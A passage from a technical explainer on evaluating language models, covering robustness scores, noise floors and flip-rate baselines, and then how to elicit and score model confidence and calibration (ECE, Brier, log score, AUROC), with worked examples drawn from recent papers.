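The other two scores start from each item's change in success probability. Let $p_{i0}$ be the model's chance of success on the original item $i$, and $\bar p_i$ its average chance over the changed versions. The change is $\Delta_i = \bar p_i - p_{i0}$, and the mean absolute change over $N$ items is

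$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

The worst-tenth loss is the average drop in success probability among the 10% of items with the largest drops. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) introduced these two scores as Instability and Worst-tail Degradation.

The opening example gives the following values. The last column shows what the same scores would be if the model had answered the original prompts twice, without the added paragraph.

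| Score | With the added paragraph | Identical prompt, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate, one run of each version | 0.230 | 0.194 |
| Right on both versions, one run of each | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Best-to-worst spread in expected accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.06 | 0 |
| Worst-tenth loss | 0.30 | 0 |

The best-to-worst spread does not detect the problem because it compares averages. The worst tenth consists of the five items that lost 0.6 and five that lost nothing, so its average loss is 0.30. The 23% flip rate overstates the problem because most of those flips would have happened anyway.

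Mean absolute change can also miss instability, because $\bar p_i$ is an average over the changed versions and opposite changes cancel out. An item that gains 0.6 under one of two paraphrases and loses 0.6 under the other has a $\Delta_i$ of zero. When a benchmark's paraphrases differ a lot, evaluators should also calculate the absolute change for each one.

### The noise floor

Nobody can observe success probabilities directly, so a benchmark has to estimate them from repeated runs. Take an item on which the model succeeds half the time. Someone runs the prompt 20 times, then runs the identical prompt another 20 times. The model might succeed 9 times in the first batch and 12 times in the second, which looks like a gain of 0.15. For success probability $p$ and $n$ runs per batch, the average absolute difference is approximately

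$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

or about 0.13 here, although nothing has changed. This is the noise floor. It is a little over 0.07 when the success probability is 0.9, and zero for an item that the model always gets right. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Adding more items doesn't lower it, because random gains and losses cancel in an average of signed changes but not in an average of absolute ones.

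Random variation inflates the worst-tenth loss more, because this measure uses only the items with the largest apparent losses. In a large benchmark made up entirely of such 50% items, it would be about 0.28 without any real effect, almost as high as the true loss of 0.30 in the opening example. Random variation also inflates the best-to-worst spread. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly and the identical benchmark is run ten times, the best run will beat the worst by about 9 percentage points on average. With five runs the gap would be about 7 points, so spreads based on different numbers of variants aren't comparable.

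Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor with a bootstrap. Their experiment had 20 runs of each question without irrelevant text, and two runs with each of ten irrelevant texts. They estimated the floor as follows:

1. For each question, they pooled the 20 marks from the runs without irrelevant text.
2. They drew 20 marks at random from this pool, with replacement, as an imitation baseline. They drew ten more pairs from the same pool to stand in for the runs with irrelevant text.
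3. They calculated the mean absolute change and the worst-tenth loss from these imitation results.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times, averaged the results, and subtracted the averages from the observed scores.

The correction can be large. GPT-5.5 had an observed worst-tenth loss of 20.6 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, but the noise floor was 10.6 points, so about half of the apparent loss came from random sampling. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the noise floor accounted for 5.3 points of the observed 6.6-point mean absolute change.

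Subtracting the noise floor tends to remove too much when there are real effects. On an item with a true loss of 0.6, sampling error makes the estimate too high about as often as too low, so the error adds almost nothing to the average absolute change, but the correction still subtracts the full floor. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the result a noise-floor correction rather than an unbiased estimate.

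They also checked the worst-tenth loss by splitting the runs in half. They used one half to pick the tenth of items with the largest apparent losses, and the other half to measure the loss on those items. An item picked because of bad luck in one half is no more likely to be unlucky in the other, so the selection does not bias the measured loss. They then swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits. The split-sample loss was higher than the corrected loss in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset, as expected if the correction subtracts too much.

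Using separate runs also guards against false correlations. For GPT-5.4, the items the model was most uncertain about without irrelevant text seemed to change most, with a correlation of 0.66 on a log-odds scale. But both quantities used the same baseline runs, and the correlation fell to 0.21 when the researchers used different runs for each. Uncertainty therefore helps somewhat to identify items that will change, but it didn't predict whether they would get better or worse.

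Rerunning prompts accounts for only one kind of uncertainty, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. The paper distinguishes this from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and does not shrink when the same questions are rerun. A claim about one fixed set of questions needs to account only for prediction noise, but a claim about a model's stability in general must account for both. Zhang and colleagues therefore also resampled the questions to get confidence intervals. The largest worst-tenth loss they observed was 65.3 points before correction, with an interval from 49.1 to 79.1.

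### What irrelevant text does to eight models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to add text that could neither help nor mislead a model. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that were common in English, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each text in a separate message before the question. They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. All runs used a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-5.4 mini marked the answers.

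The table gives each model's range over the four datasets, in percentage points. The last two columns are corrected for the noise floor.

| Model | Average change in accuracy | Mean absolute change | Worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4–4.9 | 4.3–12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3–6.2 | 7.4–26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0–5.6 | 5.4–22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2–6.9 | 4.2–27.4 |
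| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5–6.6 | 15.6–22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7–11.3 | 12.2–53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8–3.6 | 3.3–15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1–13.6 | 10.6–34.4 |

Average accuracy moved by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro didn't change at all because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Its mean absolute change was 4.3 points, and it lost an average of 19.7 points on the worst tenth of questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest mean absolute change, 13.6 points on GPQA, but it is a weaker example of cancellation because much of the change was an improvement, with accuracy rising by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest loss on the worst tenth of questions, 53.2 points, also on GPQA, although its average accuracy there fell by only 3.0 points.

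The affected questions differed from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The tenth of MMLU-Pro questions with the largest declines for one model barely overlapped with the corresponding tenth for another. Of the questions in at least one of the two groups, 9% were in both, compared with about 5% expected if the groups were chosen at random.

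Noisy estimates could produce the same lack of correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They split its runs into halves and compared the changes in one half with those in the other. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73. With estimates that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The changes were less repeatable on Humanity's Last Exam, where the halves correlated at 0.50 on average, so a lack of correlation between models is weaker evidence there. Given the lack of correlation, benchmark designers can't use one model to find the fragile questions and then test other models on those alone.

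Fragility also depended on the kind of text added. Web pages, random real tokens and earlier questions with answers all had effects, but the changes they caused in GPT-5.4 correlated with each other at only 0.37 on average on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Even ten tokens of random strings caused noticeable changes, though mostly on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens (the correlation was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5).

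Six of the eight models behind these results ran with reasoning turned off, and the other two, which can't turn it off, used their lowest setting. When GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to a little, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9% and both instability scores fell sharply. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its worst-tenth loss on the same dataset from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce the worst-tenth loss for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Models run with reasoning on should therefore show smaller effects than those in the table, though not zero.

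A model can also appear stable because its accuracy is low. GPT-4.1 answered 3.8% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, so even if it had lost all of those correct answers, its worst-tenth loss could not have exceeded 38 points. Its actual loss of 5.4 points is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Conversely, a model with accuracy close to 100% has little room to gain. Both scores should be reported with the baseline accuracy.

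### Flips that a rerun would have caused anyway

A flip rate needs a rerun baseline as much as the other scores do. If a model's success probability on an item is $p_0$ with the original prompt and $p_1$ with the changed one, a single run of each will give different marks with probability $p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0)$. Two runs of the original differ with probability $2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two runs of the changed prompt with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first leaves

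$$(p_1 - p_0)^2$$

In the opening example, the flip rate is 0.230 and the rerun rate is 0.194. The difference of 0.036 equals the average squared change, since ten of the 100 items changed by 0.6. The flip rate between identical runs measures sampling stability, and the flips beyond that rate measure perturbation stability. Separating the two requires at least two runs of each version.

Squaring has the drawback of making small changes almost disappear. If all 100 items had changed by 0.06, the mean absolute change would also be 0.06, but the extra flips would be only 0.4% of items.

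A rerun baseline isn't enough to show whether a model reacts to something in particular, such as a patient's gender, because unrelated changes in wording can also change its answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of them when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

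They then re-examined a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. The study's four kinds of change, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and two Llama models gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the effect exceeded what the model's own sampling noise would produce. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer distinguishable from that of paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits cause more flips. On one of the questions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

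Gender may still have had an effect. The re-examination used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could easily have missed a small one, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have raised the baseline flip rate that gender changes had to exceed. Still, the result undermines the habit of attributing every flip to whatever the researcher meant to change.

The flip rate can also miss real effects. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate may not change. Yang and colleagues saw this when they asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which reduces the odds by roughly 40%. The model was usually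 too certain of its answer for a shift of this size to change it. Scores based on answer probabilities can detect such shifts, if the provider makes the probabilities available.

### Separating wording from difficulty

A benchmark with many items and many wordings can divide the variation in its marks between the two. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this with 14 kinds of harmless change, including typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, and paraphrases. Let $Y$ be the mark, 1 or 0, for an item under one wording. The variance of all the marks splits into two parts:

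$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the items' average marks, so it is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance across an item's wordings, averaged over all items. Suppose a model answers four items, each in four wordings. It gets the first item right in every wording, the second wrong in every wording, and each of the other two right in two wordings. The total variance is 0.25. The item averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is $V_{\text{prompt}}$, which comes from the last two items. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a share of the total variance, which is 50% here.

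For most of the open models, about half of the variance was of this second kind. For the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also contains any run-to-run noise. An item that the model gets right half the time under every wording contributes as much to the score as one that it gets right under exactly half of the wordings. With repeats, the same method gives three parts:

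$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{run}}$$

Here $V_{\text{wording}}$ is the variation between wordings, calculated from each wording's average over repeated runs, and $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variation between runs of one wording. Romanou and colleagues also gave this version but assumed that $V_{\text{run}}$ was negligible because their decoding was close to deterministic. This assumption is less well supported for the commercial models, which they accessed through the providers' services and whose remaining randomness they couldn't measure.

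The brittleness score can also mislead because it is a share of variance. A model that gets every item right under 99 of 100 wordings is almost always right, yet its brittleness is 100% because none of its variance comes from differences between items. The size of $V_{\text{prompt}}$ therefore belongs in the report alongside the percentage.

Losses in accuracy are easier to interpret. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported average losses of up to 12%, and the October revision reports up to about 21%. The largest loss there, 21.6 points, is for Llama 3.1 8B with characters added around the prompt. This is a worst-case figure, which averages the losses from the most harmful addition on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Measured the same way, word-level damage such as typos and stray spaces lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points for GPT-5 and up to 6.5 for Claude Opus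 4.5. Paraphrases by a language model lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for GPT-5 and by 1.2 or less for the other seven models.

A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models only a fraction of a point apart, so the rank correlations are more informative. Without worked examples, the correlation between the original and new rankings averaged 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks. The line breaks could easily change which model someone chooses, while the extra spaces would hardly matter.

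### How repetition lowers an all-correct score

Requiring every answer to be right can lower a score even when the wording has no effect. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt, independent of the others, it will get all four of four attempts right 89% of the time ($0.97^4$) and all 16 of 16 right 61% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on 97% of the items and always fails on the rest, it will score 97% however many attempts are required. Real models fall between these extremes, so an all-correct score means little without the number of attempts and the single-attempt score.

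Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report all of these. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. From the number of correct runs $c$, they estimated the chance that four runs would all be right as

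$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A question's score is the share of all possible sets of four runs, drawn from its six, that contain no failure. One failure lowers the score from 1 to 0.33, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets leave out the failed run. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a model that gets three questions right on all six runs and the fourth right on five scores 0.33 for the family, even though it succeeded in 23 of 24 runs.

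The five best models had these average scores:

| What the model must get right | Attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One question, once | 1 | 96.9% |
| One question, four times | 4 | 95.5% |
| All four questions in a family, four times each | 16 | 85.8% |

Requiring a correct answer on every repeat of the same question lowered these models' scores by only 1.4 points. If their failures had been independent from run to run, the drop would have been almost 9 points. These models therefore tend to fail on the same questions every time, and sampling instability isn't their main weakness. It matters more for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, which scored 74.8% on one attempt, 60.9% when all four attempts at the same question had to be correct, and 25.6% when whole families had to be correct.

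Most of the fall to 85.8% comes from asking four questions instead of one, so it doesn't show that small changes to a question confuse the models. If success on each question were independent of success on the others, the five models would average about 83% on families, slightly below their actual score. Kelly and colleagues made this comparison for the top 12 models and found that the real scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than independent failures would give. They take this as a sign that the models have the necessary ability but don't apply it reliably, since a missing ability should cause failures throughout a family.

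That reading holds only if the four questions are equally hard. The variants could change names, clause order or details of a picture, and some have a different correct answer from the original, so they are closer to parallel questions than to paraphrases. Different models also tended to fail on the same member of a family. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random member. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although it had passed a manual check. Some variants are apparently harder for models, which is a different problem from the unpredictable, model-specific changes that Zhang and colleagues found.

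An all-correct score also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Part of the larger gap came from refusals, which counted as failures. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but those refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points. The scores are imprecise because there are only 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra's top score was 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points.

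None of these percentages describes everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once. This makes the set harder for models than ordinary easy questions. Comparisons with people also shouldn't assume that people score perfectly. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try. If their errors were independent, a person would get four such questions in a row right only about 68% of the time. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the human family score is unknown.

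## Obtaining a confidence value from a language model

The response table needs a confidence value for every answer, but there are several ways to get one from a language model, and they often give different values. Many developers don't report calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also recommends that evaluators state which kind of confidence they tested, because a model can be well calibrated on one kind and badly calibrated on another.

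| Source of confidence | Access needed | Event the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Token or sequence probability | The model's probabilities, which some providers withhold | The model writes this exact text |
| Stated percentage | Text only, sometimes with a second request | Whatever the prompt asks about, usually that the answer is right |
| Share of repeated samples that agree | Text only, but several full responses | Another run gives the same answer |
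| Hedging or declining | Text only | None, until someone assigns numbers to the words |

Only the stated percentage normally refers to the probability that the answer is correct. The other signals may still predict correctness, but nothing in their definitions implies that a value of 0.8 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

### Answer probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probability the model assigns to each option letter at the point where the answer begins. Suppose A gets 0.45, the other letters get 0.15 between them, and the remaining 0.40 goes to words such as "The". Confidence in A is then 0.45, or 0.75 if the evaluator rescales the letters to add up to 1. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that this choice changed the measured calibration error of small open models by an average of 0.149. If the model reasons before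 answering, the letter's probability is even less informative, because a model that has just written "so the answer is B" will almost certainly answer B, however weak its reasoning was.

For a free-text answer, the sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36, so a long answer can get a low confidence value even when each token is likely. Some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. This removes most of the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

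Another problem is that an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely text has a probability of only 0.5, although the correct city has a total of 0.9. The paper proposes sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other in the context of the question, and adding up the probabilities in each group. The grouping relies on another model, which matched hand-made labels in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

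Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The answer "Concave" got a likelihood score of 0.82, while "Concave lens" got 0.59, the same as the wrong answer "Convex".

### Stated percentages

Asking for a percentage works with any model, but models mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

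The rating scale also affects the result. Ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than ratings from 0 to 100 for every model tested, though the improvement for GPT-5.2 was small (from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of efficiency). When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings still clustered near the top. Evaluators usually convert a rating to its position on the scale, so a model that habitually writes 90 has a confidence of 0.90 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.75 on the 60 to 100 scale.

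In the P(True) method, the evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "true" as the confidence value. This avoids models' preference for round numbers when stating their confidence, but it requires access to token probabilities.

### Agreement among samples

One way to obtain a confidence value is to run the same prompt several times and take the share of runs that give the same answer. If 7 of 10 runs agree, the value is 0.7. This requires ten full responses, and the estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.14. Free-text answers also have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted.

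The value also depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example, where a model gives option A a probability of 0.55, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would raise the share of runs that choose A from 55% to 66% without changing the model's underlying probabilities. A model can also repeat the same mistake on every run, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's data.

### Hedging and declining

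Users see hedges such as "I think" without asking for them, but *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) warns that the meaning of hedges depends heavily on context and that they don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. To score them, an evaluator has to decide whether "probably" means 60% or 80%, and that decision affects the calibration result.

Declining to answer gives even less information. At best, it indicates that confidence was below some unknown threshold, but the model may instead have declined because of a content rule unrelated to doubt. Benchmark scoring can also discourage declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential benchmarks and found that nearly all give no credit for expressing uncertainty, so an unsure model can gain marks only by guessing. To study when models decline, *Causal Evidence that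 Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured confidence in a round where models could not decline, so that the decision to decline couldn't influence the measurement.

### Confidence in a response and in a model's ability

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 runs, and we want a confidence value for one of the 30 incorrect responses. The ideal confidence in that response is 0, but the ideal estimate of the model's chance of answering the question correctly is 0.7. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the first target response calibration and the second capability calibration.

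Let $s$ be the confidence value, $C$ the mark of one response (1 or 0), and $\mu$ the model's chance of success on the question. If $s$ is the same for every run, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-C)^2] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

With $s = \mu = 0.7$, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.21. An exact estimate of the model's ability therefore has an error of 0.21 when scored against single responses, entirely because of variation between runs.

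To measure $\mu$, Yang, Wu and colleagues ran each question 100 times, which leaves a standard error of at most 0.05. This takes a lot of compute, so the choice of target should depend on how people will use the confidence value. They need response confidence to decide whether to accept a particular answer, but to decide which model should get a question, or how many attempts to make, they need the chance of success before any answer exists.

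The difference is clear when the model makes several attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, or 99% for four attempts at the question above. A forecast based only on one wrong response would be 0. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, forecasts for Qwen3-8B based on whether a single response was correct had a mean squared error of 0.05 for one attempt and 0.15 for 64. Forecasts from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations had an error of 0.05 for one attempt and 0.01 for 64.

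Agreement among samples directly measures ability only when the most common answer is right. If 70% of runs give answer B and B is wrong, the model's chance of success is at most 30%.

### When to ask

A model that rates its confidence before reasoning has only the question to go on, so it can only estimate its general chance of success. After reasoning, it can also use the steps it wrote and the answer it reached. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to give both ratings in one response. They trained the early rating to match the share of correct answers among several responses to the same question, and the late rating to match the score of the response it appeared in.

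Finlay and colleagues tested whether this pairing mattered by swapping the targets and comparing the late ratings. On three question sets unlike the training data, the original pairing gave a lower calibration error for both models. On GPQA, for example, the larger model's error was 0.025 with the original pairing and 0.143 with the swapped one. On mathematics problems like those used in training, the swapped pairing was slightly better for the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028), so the original pairing's advantage is clearest on unfamiliar material.

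The smaller model's ratings changed little during reasoning. On the unfamiliar questions, they rose by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The late rating may also be anchored to the early one, which is already in the text when the model writes the late one. To compare the two without this anchoring, a benchmark should collect them in separate runs and match each late rating to the response it describes.

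A third option is to show the model the question and an answer in a fresh session. The model's confidence then depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models identical answers to MMLU questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely, and the percentages from Llama 3.1 70B differed by only 1.5 points.

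Telling the model that the answer came from the user also improved calibration, but the design of the test favours that result. The researchers showed each model all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and lowering confidence usually improved calibration. A model's own answers are right much more often, so the same drop in confidence could make it underconfident. An evaluator should test this method on the model's own answers.

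### Internal and stated confidence

A model's activations can predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence can. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, recorded activations from three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered questions, without asking them for a confidence value. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 runs. When they grouped the questions into bins, the probe's output for Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

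A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the directions associated with high accuracy and high stated confidence were partly opposite, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. Asking these models for their confidence separately may therefore work better than asking for it in the same response as the solution.

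The gap matters in practice because a model that states a poor percentage may still have useful information about its own errors. But the probe had an advantage, since it was trained on marked answers and the model had nothing equivalent when it stated a percentage. The two signals may still be related even though the probe directions are nearly perpendicular, because activations along different directions can be correlated. The models are also small, and newer ones may differ.

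Stated confidence is uninformative partly because models tend to give certain numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the ratings clustered on the same few high values even when the answers were wrong.

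Training that rewarded good calibration still left some confidence ratings almost unused. Reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings that a model produces, so it rarely reinforces those the model almost never gives. In Qwen3-8B, the training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make confidence better at separating right from wrong answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale.

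### Refusals and missing values

Before the run, evaluators should fix the exact confidence prompt, the scale, what the model is shown when it gives the rating, and the rules for refusals and unreadable replies, and they should publish all of these with the results. Each rating must also refer to the answer that the grader marked. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used separate prompts for token probabilities and stated confidence, and notes that the two prompts can produce different answers. Marking one answer and using the confidence from the other would make the comparison meaningless.

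Whether a confidence value can be extracted from a model's reply can depend on the wording of the prompt. With one wording of the task, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three datasets. With three other wordings, they could extract one from between 29% and 100% of replies, depending on the dataset. Averaging over all the wordings would have hidden the failure.

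The rule for handling missing confidence values can change the conclusion about calibration. Suppose 80 of 100 answers come with 90% confidence and 72 of them are right, while the other 20 have no readable confidence and 10 of them are right. If the evaluator drops the 20, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. If the evaluator records them as 0% confidence, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) did, the gap is 0.10. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) compared dropping missing scores with replacing them by the median for the same problem. Reporting the share of answers with missing confidence, and their accuracy, lets readers judge how much the rule matters.

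Refusals need their own category. If a model replies "I don't know" with 95% confidence, it may be 95% sure that it doesn't know. Marking that reply wrong counts a sensible response as extreme overconfidence. Refusals can also be common. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, one trained version of Mistral declined 34.5% of the questions in one dataset. The paper identified refusals from set phrases but didn't count a bare "none", which can be a correct answer.

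### How a wrong mark becomes apparent miscalibration

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often a grader marks its answers right, so grading errors look like errors in the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, and on 10% of those to which it gives 10%. If the grader makes random mistakes on 5% of answers, it will mark 86% of the first group as right (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), and the model will look overconfident by 4 points. It will mark 14% of the second group as right, and the model will look underconfident by 4 points.

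Systematic errors can be much larger. Karmakar and Chatterjee found one in their own grading software, which looked for the answer letter at the start of a reply or of its last line. When they asked five models to reason step by step on a science test, measured accuracy fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%. Changing only the grader reversed most of the drop. Under the original grader, a model with 80% confidence would have looked overconfident by at least 60 points because of where it wrote its answer.

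In free-text answers, the same feature can affect both confidence and the mark. Sequence probability is lower for long answers, and graders that count words shared with a short reference answer also penalise length. A long, correct answer then gets low confidence and a mark of 0, which makes the confidence measure look better at finding errors than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence measures using seven automatic graders. Answer length alone, used as the confidence measure, did well with word-overlap graders but came last when language models did the grading.

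The model graders also agreed best with people's marks on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking model graders against people's marks before using them on a new task, and warn against using the same model both to grade answers and to supply the confidence values. If that model gives a wrong answer high confidence and also grades it as correct, the confidence will appear justified.

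## Scoring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. Discrimination is how well the model gives more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. If it reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly, but its 98% can't be read as a probability of being right, because every answer with that score is wrong.

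### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculates the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. Each bin becomes a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

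Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. ECE does not show the direction of each gap, so a report should also give the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

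Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which 23 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in every bin, so both models have an ECE of 0. But B's confidence scores are more useful, because someone with time to check 40 answers would find 17 of B's 20 errors by checking the less confident ones. With A, they would have to pick 40 at random and find about 8.

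### Brier score, log score and AUROC

Three other scores do distinguish the two models:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | lower |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | lower |
| Log score | 0.500 | 0.392 | lower |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | higher |

With $c_i$ as the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ as its mark (1 or 0), the first two are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right]$$

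Some papers leave out the minus sign in the log score, so that higher is better.

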